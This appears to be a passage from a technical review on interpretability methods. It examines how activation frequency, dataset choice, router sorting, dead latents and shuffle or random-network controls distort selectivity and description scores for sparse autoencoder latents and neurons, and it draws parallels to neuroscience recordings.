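Even if every latent has a fair score, the average for an SAE depends on how researchers weight them. The usual method is to sample latents uniformly, so one that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires on half of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that this can hide frequent latents that nobody can interpret. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by activation frequency:

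weighted average = sum of (*pᵢ* × *sᵢ*) ÷ sum of *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the activation frequency of latent *i* and *sᵢ* is its description score. This is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the firings in a body of text.

They illustrate the problem with an SAE in which most latents detect specific pairs of adjacent words, and a few others account for the rest of the reconstruction of the model's activations. If 15,900 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and another 100 each fire on half of all tokens and score 0, the uniform average is 0.89. But an average token activates about 16 of the first group and 50 of the second, so the average weighted by firing rate is only 0.22.

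Smith and colleagues tried this weighting on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Gemma 2 9B. They had changed the training penalty of one design to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. Unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern between designs. Weighted average scores fell in nearly all of the SAEs as more latents were active at a time, but those of the modified design improved at high numbers of active latents. Within SAEs, latents that fired more often tended to score lower.

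Some of that last trend may come from the test. The judge estimated the strongest activation in each passage, using a mix of activating and non-activating examples. If a latent fires at random on 10% of tokens, only 3% of 32-token passages and about one in 700,000 128-token passages contain no activations. The non-activating examples for such a latent could be very unusual, which may make its description harder to test.

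Smith and colleagues were unsure whether suppressing frequent latents was an improvement, because the penalty might split each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split doesn't raise the weighted average if the scores stay the same. In the example, splitting the 100 frequent latents into 1,000 that each fire on 5% of tokens leaves the average at 0.22, because their total frequency hasn't changed. But if rarer latents are easier to tell apart from random text, the new latents could score higher without being more interpretable.

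Frequency weighting also gives little weight to rare but important concepts. A latent for instructions on making a nerve agent might fire on one token in a million, which would give it 1/500,000 of the weight of a latent that fires on half of all tokens. The weighted average is useful for understanding a typical passage, but a search for dangerous knowledge requires the individual scores of rare latents.

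## The choice of texts and the choice of units

A unit's firing rate depends on the inputs used to measure it. The invented chemistry unit from earlier fires on 1% of tokens in general text, which gives it an excess kurtosis of 95. If it fires on 20% of the tokens in a collection of chemistry papers, its excess kurtosis there is 0.25, even though the model is the same.

Lehky and colleagues showed this effect in recordings with the resampling test described earlier, in which adding copies of each neuron's stronger responses lowered mean kurtosis. New pictures, however, would evoke strong responses in only some neurons. Adding a hundred faces would lower the scores of neurons that respond to faces and slightly raise those of many others, changing the ranking as well as the average.

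Lehky and colleagues also simulated adding 100 effective pictures or 100 ineffective ones to the original 806. They found that mean population kurtosis hardly changed, going from 12.51 to 12.09 with the effective pictures and to 12.73 with the ineffective ones. But both new means still include the original 806 pictures. The added pictures alone must have had a mean kurtosis of about 8.7 for the effective set and 14.5 for the ineffective set, so population sparseness depended on the pictures too.

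A narrow set of texts can also hide one of a unit's functions. A neuron that fires on both chess and cooking looks monosemantic if it is tested only on text from a chess forum. Shone and Dunlap list this kind of problem among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. They cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations changed with the dataset.

### Tokens that a router has already sorted

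In a mixture-of-experts model, the router determines which texts reach a neuron. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared neurons inside experts with neurons in dense models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the concept from the activations of a few neurons. When given one neuron, probes on expert neurons often had F1 scores close to 1, while probes on dense-model neurons scored much lower. The researchers concluded that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

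The experts had an easier test, however. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent it, and they acknowledge that the router had already acted as a coarse filter. Suppose that, from a balanced set, an expert receives 90% of the examples of a concept and 10% of the other tokens. Examples then make up 90% of its test set. Unless the researchers balance that set again, a probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for a dense model tested on the full set. Recall also covers only the tokens the expert received, so an expert that gets a tenth of the examples can still have a recall of 1.

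The study also took the best result for each concept, and a mixture-of-experts model has more results to choose from. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts has 1,024 candidates, whereas a dense model with 32 layers has 32. The best of 1,024 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 32, especially if some experts receive few test tokens.

Scores were higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. More selective neurons would explain this trend, but so would a router that is stricter about which tokens it sends to each expert.

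inneratom-ai tested the sorting explanation more directly, measuring selectivity by how few distinct tokens a neuron's strongest activations fall on. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. In two models, inneratom-ai then grouped the same tokens by k-means, a standard algorithm for putting similar items together, instead of by router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

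Sorting tokens among experts can make even a neuron with random weights look selective. If an expert receives only punctuation, and the vocabulary has 20 punctuation tokens, every neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on at most 20 distinct tokens.

The result may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its expert routing depends much less on the current token. So far, inneratom-ai has not run the check on that model.

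Scores computed only on the tokens routed to an expert are still useful for some purposes. The expert's neurons never run on other tokens, so a neuron that fires only on closing brackets within this set reliably indicates a closing bracket, even if most of its selectivity comes from the router. But the score measures the router and the neuron together, so it is weak evidence that routing has made the neurons themselves more selective.

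### Words with several meanings

A neuron that detects the word "bank" fires on texts about lenders and texts about rivers. A score that compares the subjects of those texts will count it as polysemantic, although it responds to one word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word, and compared MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pair:

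| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. To measure the size of the effect, Ait Hou and Hwa divided the difference between these two overlaps by the difference between the overlap for the same word with the same meaning and the overlap for unrelated words. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so word form mattered less in later layers.

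Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for individual neurons that detect word forms. For each word, they picked the 50 neurons that fired most consistently and specifically for it, without using the labels for meaning. About 67% of these neurons barely distinguished the word's meanings. They then corrected the neurons' polysemanticity scores by subtracting the inflation expected in each layer. This reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers, so most of the flagged neurons stayed flagged. They call this correction a conservative lower bound because they counted only 50 detectors per word.

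Ait Hou and Hwa also found that 18–36% of the SAE latents active on these words did not distinguish their meanings. This group may include many latents that are simply active very often, since a latent with the same output on every input would also fail to distinguish meanings. Their main example is a latent that responds similarly to both meanings of 232 words, and they conclude that it encodes word form. But it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be detecting a particular word.

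### Common and rare words

A unit that detects a single token fires as often as that token appears. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. The table applies this law to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and each row describes one perfect on-off detector.

| Rank of the detector's token | Share of text | Firings in 2 million tokens | Excess kurtosis |
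|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 175,000 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.88% | 17,500 | 109 |
| 100 | 0.088% | 1,750 | 1,130 |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | 175 | 11,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.00088% | 18 | 114,000 |

The detectors are equally selective, but kurtosis ranks them by how rare their tokens are.

Skewed frequencies can also make a unit with no preference look selective. By the same law, a unit that fires at random has about 46% of its firings on the 100 most common tokens. Herbst and colleagues allowed for this when they measured how specialised each expert's tokens were. They compared each expert's mix of tokens with the mix for its whole layer, and also simulated an expert that received the same number of tokens at random.

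### Cells that electrodes miss

Selectivity scores also depend on which units researchers measure. With a conventional metal electrode, they find a neuron by its spikes, so they can easily miss one that rarely fires. Lehky and colleagues thought they had probably missed few silent cells, because the distribution of their selectivity scores had a single peak and no second one at the high end. But cells too quiet to record would not have produced a second peak, even if there were many of them.

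Even the cells that researchers record may respond to nothing in the experiment. In *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*, Waydo (2008) analysed 1,425 units from the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Patients saw about 100 pictures, and most neurons responded strongly to none of them. Waydo found that sparseness scores calculated directly from such recordings are extremely sensitive to noise. For example, a cell that fires five spikes for one of 100 pictures and none for the others has an activity fraction of 0.01. If it instead averages 0.2 spikes for each of the others, the fraction rises to 0.21.

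Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, worked instead from the number of pictures that each unit responded to, using published recordings with about 100 pictures. If every cell responds to the same share of pictures, *α*, the probability that a cell responds to *k* of *S* pictures is

P(*k*) = [*S*! ÷ (*k*! × (*S* − *k*)!)] × *αᵏ* × (1 − *α*)^(*S* − *k*)

No single value of *α* came close to fitting the data. For the hippocampus, a model with two groups of cells fitted well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of pictures and the other 93% responding to 0.1%.

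A model with a single group of cells doesn't fit because some cells respond to several pictures while most respond to none. In the two-group model, cells respond to an average of 0.275 pictures out of 100. If every cell had that same average, about one in 100,000 would respond to five or more pictures, compared with about 800 in 100,000 in the two-group model.

Describing only the responsive cells therefore misrepresents the rest. In this model, about 15% of cells respond to at least one of 100 pictures, and those cells respond to an average of 1.8% of the pictures. That is close to the 1–3% reported earlier for units in this region, but 18 times the figure for the quiet majority of cells.

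The figure of 0.1% is less certain than the existence of a quiet majority, because the counts would look the same if noise in silent cells passed the response threshold once per 1,000 pictures. Some units also combined several cells, but Magyar and Collins found that allowing for this made the difference between the two groups larger. Their model fitted less well in some other parts of the medial temporal lobe.

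Hromádka and colleagues avoided most of this selection in their recordings from rat auditory cortex by attaching a glass pipette to one cell at a time, which works whether or not the cell fires. Some selection may remain if quiet cells are easier or harder to attach to. Half of the neurons tested showed no change in firing rate for any sound, though they might respond to sounds that were not played. Spontaneous rates followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve. The exponential distribution that earlier studies had usually reported fitted these data worse, particularly at low rates.

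### Dead latents and minimum counts

SAE evaluations have a similar problem with dead latents, which never fire on the available texts and so can't get a meaningful score. But researchers know how many latents an SAE has, so they can count the missing ones. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports the share of dead latents in SAEs for medical search, trained on the outputs of two embedding models:

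| Active latents per text | Dead, BGE (3,072 latents) | Dead, Gemini (9,216 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.4% | 29.4% |
| 128 | 1.2% | 14.1% |
| 256 | 1.0% | 4.1% |

The researchers then added an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the other latents. With 64 active latents, this loss cut the number of dead latents in the Gemini SAE from 2,713 to 38.

Evaluations often exclude rare latents as well as dead ones. This is reasonable when a latent has too few firings to score reliably, but it can remove a large share of an SAE:

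- Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 latents in SAEBench, chosen from those that are not dead, using two million tokens. If firings are independent, a latent that fires once per million tokens has a 14% chance of never firing in that much text. For one that fires once per ten million, the chance is 82%.
- *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) required at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, or about one per 196,000 tokens. In the Zipf's law example, this would exclude the detectors for about two thirds of the vocabulary, although their tokens make up only 9% of the text.
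- *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* sampled 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, and nine of them failed a further screen. The results therefore represent about 38% of latents.

In the SAE for BLIP2 described earlier, about 94% of latents dropped out of the average.

Some studies replace the latents they exclude. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared latents that stop firing when an adjective is added to a prompt with latents that keep firing. The researchers discarded any latent that had no activations left after they set aside its strongest ones, and used extra candidates to keep 100 latents in each group. The latents that stopped firing weakly tended to have lower interpretability scores. The exclusion rule could have contributed to this difference if it removed more latents from one group than the other.

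Excluding rare latents can raise or lower an average, depending on whether they score below or above the other latents. For example, a hypothetical SAE might have 10,000 latents: 2,000 dead, 3,000 rare, 4,500 moderately active with an average score of 0.80, and 500 very active with an average score of 0.60.

| Latents in the average | Average if rare latents score 0.90 | Average if rare latents score 0.60 |
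|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, counting dead ones as zero | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| The 8,000 that fire | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| The 5,000 that are not rare | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Benchmarks differ on whether to include dead latents in their scores. SAEBench leaves them out of its interpretability score. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, counts them separately but averages its accuracy measures over all latents. If dead latents count as zero, an SAE with 29% dead latents and an average F1 of 0.80 for the others would score 0.57.

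Leaving dead latents out of the average can lower an SAE's score when the SAE improves. Suppose 3,000 of an SAE's 10,000 latents are dead and the rest average 0.85. If better training revives the dead ones with an average of 0.75 and leaves the others unchanged, the SAE's average falls to 0.82, even though it has more usable latents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, estimates that a difference of 0.016 in SAEBench's interpretability score is enough to distinguish two SAEs reliably. In one of Chanin's tests, a trained SAE scored 0.790 and one with random weights scored 0.694, so a fall of 0.03 is almost a third of that gap.

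Dead latents may have distorted an early SAEBench result on feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with "s" might not fire on "short" because another latent detects that word. Karvonen and colleagues first found less absorption in SAEs with the older ReLU design than in others. After they improved the training, the same design had the most absorption, and they now believe that a large number of dead latents caused the earlier result. This is plausible because an SAE with many dead latents is effectively narrower, and they found less absorption in narrower SAEs of most designs. But the training method changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dead latents.

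Minimum counts can also restrict which concepts a benchmark tests. Chanin built artificial tasks from pairs of features, using 60,000 samples and requiring at least 100 for each combination of the two features being present or absent. Two independent, equally common features meet this requirement only if each is present in at least about 4% of samples. Chanin also tried to build tasks from the rarest 12,288 of the 16,384 features, but none had enough samples, so the test covered only the more common features.

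Rare latents can be among the easiest to interpret. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports no correlation between how often latents fired and how well their descriptions predicted when they fired. One of the best descriptions, with an F1 of 0.97, was for a latent that detects a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle beneath the lungs). This latent fired on 159 of 500,000 tokens, so requiring at least 250 examples would have excluded it with a sample of that size.

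## Controls for firing rate and what each one leaves in

The weakest controls for firing rate put all units on the same scale, and the strongest compare the network with an untrained one. Stronger controls also remove more of the units' real selectivity, so the right choice depends on the claim being tested.

### Dividing by a unit's mean or spread

Dividing a unit's activations by their mean or standard deviation makes strongly and weakly active units comparable. This can correct part of the error in population sparseness, but it does not change lifetime sparseness or contrast indices, which do not depend on scale.

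Division can also make frequency matter where it didn't before. If an on-off unit fires on a share *p* of tokens, dividing by the mean gives each firing a value of 1/*p*. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives it a value of √((1 − *p*)/*p*).

| Share of tokens on which the unit fires | Size of a firing after dividing by the mean | Size after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation |
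|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 31.6 |

If we used these values to rank units by how strongly they respond to a token, a unit that fires rarely would rank above one that fires often whenever both fired, even if the rare one fired at random.

### Comparing units that fire equally often

Another control sorts units into bands by activation frequency and compares only units in the same band. This removes most of the effect of frequency if the bands are narrow. In a band from 0.1% to 1%, the kurtosis of an on-off unit still falls from 995 to 95 as frequency rises.

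Units that fire equally often can also differ in resting level, in how much their activations vary, and in how their firings cluster. Matching on frequency would pair a latent that fires once in each of 1,000 documents with one that fires 1,000 times across 50 documents, although chance affects the second latent's score far more.

Matching works badly when the firing rates of two groups of units barely overlap. Suppose most neurons in a model are active on 10–50% of tokens and most SAE latents on less than 1%. The matched sample would contain the neurons that fire least often and the latents that fire most often. Even if the comparison of those units is fair, we might learn little from it about typical neurons and latents.

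A related control deletes firings at random until every unit has as many as the one with the fewest. Chance still inflates the scores, but now by the same amount for all units without a preference. It inflates the scores of selective units less. If the least active unit has ten firings, the control also discards 99% of the data for a unit with 1,000. Repeating the deletion and averaging the scores makes the result more stable but doesn't remove the bias of a ten-firing sample.

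### Shuffling a unit's activations over tokens

A shuffle deals a unit's activations out to the tokens at random. The shuffled unit has the same activation frequency, mean activation and resting level as the real one, but no preference. Scoring many shuffles gives a rate-matched null, which is the score to expect from a unit with those activation values and no preference. Here is an invented case, with the standard deviation across shuffles after the ± sign:

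| Unit | Score | Rate-matched null | Score minus null | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.18 | 9 |

A looks more than twice as selective as B on the raw score, but B's margin over its null is more than three times A's. If the shuffled scores follow a bell curve, about one shuffle in four would give A a score of 0.70 or more, while almost none would give B a score as high as the one it got.

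A may still be the more selective unit. Nulls of about these sizes are typical of the class selectivity index when units fire ten times and 1,000 times across 20 categories. With so few firings, A would have to score about 0.79 to beat 97.5% of its shuffles, so the test could easily miss a weak preference. The null shows that A's score is poor evidence of a preference, and finding out whether A has one requires more text.

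Each shuffle must repeat every choice that depended on the real data. The class selectivity index uses whichever category has the highest average, so we must choose the top category again after each shuffle. If we kept the real unit's top category, the average null index for a unit with ten firings would fall from about 0.65 to about −0.4, and almost any unit would look selective. Similarly, if a model writes a description from the real activations and a judge tests it on shuffled ones, the null scores don't include any advantage that comes from fitting the description to the data.

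Shuffling does not correct every score. It leaves lifetime sparseness unchanged, so the difference between the score and its null is always zero. It also does not remove the effect of resting level on contrast indices. With plenty of data, the null is near 0, so subtracting it barely changes the index, and a unit that outputs 15 and 5 in the two conditions still has half the index of one that outputs 10 and 0.

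In their study of mice in a maze, Huang and colleagues shuffled each neuron's activity 1,000 times. They labelled a neuron selective if its real index was above the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled indices or below the 2.5th. By this test, about 35 of their 692 neurons would count as selective even if none had a preference.

The number of false positives grows with the number of units tested. Testing 16,000 SAE latents at the 5% level would produce about 800 false positives if none had a preference. One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but each latent would then need at least 320,000 shuffles, because 1,000 shuffles can't establish a probability much below one in 1,000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people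 in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

### Shuffling within tokens or documents

A plain shuffle breaks every link between a unit and the text, so a unit's selectivity can exceed the null for reasons unrelated to the concept of interest. Some shuffles keep part of the structure to rule out a particular explanation.

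We can test whether a unit responds to more than a token's identity by shuffling its activations only among appearances of the same token. Each "bank", for example, gets the activation the unit had on another "bank". We can allow for clusters of firings by leaving the activations in place and shuffling the subject labels of whole documents. The table shows whether four invented units, given enough documents, would score above each null on a measure of how strongly their firings favour one subject.

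| Unit | Shuffle over all tokens | Shuffle within each token | Shuffle of document labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every "bank" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fires on "bank" only when it means a lender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fires in long bursts in a few arbitrary documents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fires on random tokens | No | No | No |

The bursting unit resembles the earlier latent that had no preference, fired 1,000 times in 50 documents, and had a class selectivity index of 0.44. A plain shuffle would give a null of about 0.12, so the latent would look strongly selective. Shuffling the document labels would give a null of about 0.44, which matches the latent's index.

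This protection makes it harder to detect preferences in units that fire in few documents. With 20 equally common subjects, two documents share a subject by chance about 5% of the time, and three all share one about 0.25% of the time. A latent that fires in only two documents could therefore never score higher than 97.5% of its shuffles, however selective it is.

A shuffle within tokens gives a unit no credit for detecting a word. This is reasonable when testing whether the unit represents a meaning, but a unit that fires on every comma and nothing else would score the same as its null. Neither shuffle controls for a token's position in a document. A unit that fires at the start of every document will seem selective for titles and dates unless we swap activations only between tokens at the same position.

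Huang and colleagues' four shuffles also differ in how much structure they keep. One shuffles activity freely in time. Another moves each calcium event together with the few seconds of signal after it, and sets everything else to zero. A third moves each event together with all the signal up to the next event. The last shifts the whole recording by a random amount. Across 120 combinations of settings, the shuffle was one of the settings that substantially changed which neurons counted as selective. Anyone who reports that a neuron is "significantly selective" therefore needs to name the shuffle they used.

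A null can also reproduce a suspected cause of selectivity. For example, inneratom-ai used k-means groups to mimic the router's sorting. Shuffling across all tokens would have destroyed the sorting, so it could not have been used to measure how much selectivity comes from sorting alone.

### Random directions

A shuffled unit gives the score to expect from activity unrelated to the text. A random direction adds a baseline that does respond to the text but wasn't chosen for its meaning. To make one, we draw a random weight for each coordinate of the model's activations and take their weighted sum on every token. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as baselines when they studied what neurons compute.

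Comparing neurons with random directions doesn't by itself control for firing rate. Suppose a layer has 4,096 on-off neurons that each fire independently on a random 1% of tokens. Each neuron has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A direction that mixes all of them, with weights of equal size and random sign, has an excess kurtosis of 95/4,096, or about 0.02. Each neuron therefore scores about 4,000 times higher than the random direction, although none of them is selective.

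One control is to count a random direction as active only when its output is in its top 1%, so that it is active as often as the neurons. We can then check whether the neurons' active tokens have more in common than the direction's do. In this example they would not, since neither the neurons nor the direction has anything to do with the text.

Random directions in a real model are a harder test. Texts on similar subjects tend to produce similar activations, so the top 1% of texts along a random direction may share a recognisable subject. If neurons still score higher at the same firing rate, they are probably a better basis than an arbitrary one. But this test doesn't show how neurons compare with SAE latents, or whether the grouping by subject comes from training or from the words themselves.

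### Networks with random weights

To find out whether a score reflects anything the model learned, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on random versions of the same models. The models belong to the Pythia family and have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each had five versions:

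| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | All weights, but each weight matrix keeps the mean and variance it had after training |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | As above, except for the weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training |
| Noise control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token appears; the model's weights are the trained ones |

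The researchers trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE was 64 times as wide as the layer it read and kept 32 latents active per token. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and used the same model as the judge in a fuzzing test. They measured the judge's success by the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5.

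In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped from layer to layer, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower. Results were similar when the detection test replaced fuzzing, and for some SAEs trained on a billion tokens. The SAEs' reconstruction quality also did not clearly separate trained from random networks.

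Every SAE kept 32 latents active, so the trained and random versions of a model had the same average activation frequency, and that average can't explain differences between them. The spread of frequencies around the average and the number of dead latents could still differ.

Firing frequency may also help explain why scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. An SAE 64 times as wide as its layer has 32,768 latents in the smallest Pythia model and 262,144 in the largest. With 32 latents active per token, the average latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens in the smallest model and 0.012% in the largest. The researchers suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes the test easier. This would apply to random networks too, so higher scores in larger models needn't mean that those models have learned clearer concepts.

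The latents of random and trained networks did differ in how widely each latent's strongest activations spread over the vocabulary. The spread was usually lower in random networks, which suggests that many of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as it would if latents came to represent more abstract concepts.

A latent that fires on one word in a random network is selective for that word, and a good description of it should score highly. The network passes information about each word through its layers without having learned anything, and the SAE finds that information. High average scores are therefore evidence that latents have describable inputs, but not that the latents reflect anything the model learned. The researchers don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

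The result also doesn't hold for every model. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* found that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. A study of chess models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The researchers suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts are often tied to rare words, so the input is already sparse in a meaningful way. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not match any rare feature in the raw game record.

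Random weights may also add sparseness. The researchers fed a small random network artificial data built from either sparse features or plain noise. SAEs could represent the sparse data much more compactly than the noise, but the difference was much smaller for the network's outputs.

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability findings should be tested against explicit alternative hypotheses about what a network computes. A random network is a suitable null for testing whether a latent reflects training, but not for testing whether a unit is selective. If we subtracted the random network's average score from the trained network's, a perfect comma detector in the trained network might score close to zero, because random networks can contain comma detectors too.

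### When low frequency is part of the effect

Controlling for firing rate can also remove a real difference in selectivity. Suppose a concept appears in 0.1% of tokens. Unit X fires on exactly those tokens, while unit Y fires on them and on another 0.9% that are unrelated. All of X's firings are on tokens where the concept appears, compared with 10% of Y's.

X fires on 0.1% of tokens and Y on 1%, so matching on frequency would never compare them. A regression that adjusts for frequency could attribute the whole difference of 90 percentage points to firing rate. But Y fires more often because it is less selective, so holding frequency constant removes the effect we want to measure.

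Other controls avoid this mistake. If we delete nine in ten of Y's firings at random, Y fires as often as X, but still only 10% of its firings belong to the concept. If we shuffle each unit over all tokens, the null is 0.1% for both, since a randomly chosen token has a 0.1% chance of belonging to the concept. Subtracting it leaves 99.9% for X and 9.9% for Y. The risk of over-correction therefore comes mainly from holding frequency constant, and much less from asking what a unit would score by chance. (Subtracting a shuffled score can still over-correct when a very selective unit has few firings, as it did for information per spike.)

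With labelled text, a better control is to divide a unit's firing rate by the frequency of its concept. This ratio is 1 for X and 10 for Y. A perfect comma detector would also have a ratio of 1, even though it would fire 50 times as often as X if commas make up 5% of tokens. The ratio therefore doesn't penalise a unit for having a common concept. We also need to check that the unit fires on its concept, because a unit that fires at random could have a ratio of 1 by coincidence.

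Without labels, we can't easily tell whether a unit fires rarely because its concept is rare or because it responds to only some examples of a common one. Reporting results both with and without matching on firing rate would at least show how much they depend on it. If SAE latents score higher than neurons before matching but not after, firing rate accounts for the difference statistically, but the latents could still be more selective.

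### Spikes and selectivity in the auditory cortex

Firing rate can matter more than selectivity for how much a group of neurons reveals about a stimulus. *Rate, not selectivity, determines neuronal population coding accuracy in auditory cortex* (Sun and Barbour, 2017) tested this with 171 neurons from the primary auditory cortex of marmosets (small monkeys). The animals heard six half-second pure tones, spaced an octave apart.

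Just after a sound begins, neurons in this area fire at a high rate and respond to many sounds. Their firing then settles to a lower rate, and each neuron responds to fewer sounds. According to the prevailing theory, the early response signals that there is a sound, and the later, more selective response identifies it.

Sun and Barbour trained three kinds of decoders, which are programs that guess the tone from the neurons' spikes. One finds the combinations of neurons that best separate the tones. The other two choose the tone whose average response is closest to the current response, one by distance and the other by angle. With windows of 15 milliseconds, all three were most accurate just after the tone began, when the neurons were least selective. With longer windows, the later response reached about the same accuracy.

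They then chose windows that contained a fixed total number of spikes. Accuracy was now almost the same throughout the tone, and it rose when they allowed more spikes. The number of spikes therefore predicted accuracy, and the higher selectivity of the later response did not visibly improve it.

Random variation in spike counts can explain this. If spikes follow a Poisson process, in which they occur at random around an underlying rate, then

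relative variation in the count = 1 ÷ √(rate × length of window)

A neuron that fires at 40 spikes per second averages 4 spikes in 100 milliseconds, with a relative variation of 50%. At 10 spikes per second, it needs 400 milliseconds to reach the same relative variation. None of the recorded neurons departed significantly from this pattern. In a simulation, Sun and Barbour lowered every neuron's rate by the same proportion and lengthened the time window to match, and accuracy did not change.

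Tuning still matters, because if every neuron responded equally to all six tones, no number of spikes would identify the tone. The tones were also an octave apart, so the experiment didn't test whether selective neurons help distinguish similar sounds.

The measure of selectivity may depend on firing rate. Sun and Barbour counted how many tones significantly raised each neuron's rate, and a small rise is harder to detect than a large one. If all of a neuron's responses shrank by the same proportion, some would no longer be significant and the neuron would look more selective. The count also leaves out tones that lowered the rate, although such decreases were common in the later response and could help identify a tone. The change in selectivity may therefore have been smaller than it seemed, which would make its lack of effect less surprising.

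A later study of the auditory pathway, *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* (2025), also found that both the timing and the number of a neuron's spikes carried more information when sounds evoked higher firing rates. Reliability depended less on a neuron's tuning at later stages of the pathway.

Correcting for firing rate can remove the effect a study is trying to measure. Comparing windows of equal length shows how quickly the brain could identify a sound, while comparing equal numbers of spikes shows how much each spike contributes to identifying it. This argument doesn't extend to language models, because their neurons don't have the noise that spiking neurons have.

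### Scoring what a unit contributes

The scores so far depend on which inputs make a unit fire. Another option is to score what the unit adds to the model's output, as Shone and Dunlap did in Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (Anthropic, November 2026). They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

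Shone and Dunlap interpreted each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is meant to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing. It uses Jacobians, tables that show how much each number in a later layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in text gives each layer one fixed way to convert a vector into a list of tokens. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

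The "John" neuron described earlier shows how the two approaches can differ. An automated description of what activates this neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its fixed vector, and this reversed vector promotes the name.

A neuron can therefore fire on unrelated subjects and still contribute one concept. If each pole adds a different concept, the neuron never adds both at once. So the 1% figure doesn't contradict earlier findings that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It suggests that many of those neurons do the same thing each time, which makes them easier to interpret than they seem from their inputs.

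### Whether contribution escapes the confound

Like vocabulary kurtosis, a score based only on the direction of a neuron's output vector doesn't depend on firing rate. But the 1% figure is a share of cases, so it depends on how often each neuron appears among them.

In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 neurons, 500 fire on 10% of tokens and always add one concept. The other 9,500 fire on 0.01% of tokens, and half of them add two unrelated concepts every time they fire. An average token has 50 firings from the first group and about one from the second. Only 0.9% of randomly sampled firings add two concepts, compared with 47.5% of randomly sampled neurons. A sample of firings can therefore give a figure like Shone and Dunlap's even when almost half the neurons add two unrelated concepts. The same figure is much stronger evidence about neurons in general if the sample gives every neuron equal weight.

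Weighting by contribution favours strong firings as well as frequent ones. Suppose a neuron fires ten times on Colorado with an activation of 10, and 100 times on unrelated subjects with an activation of 1. Colorado accounts for 9% of its firings but half of its total output. If we square the activations before adding them up, Colorado's share of the total is 91%.

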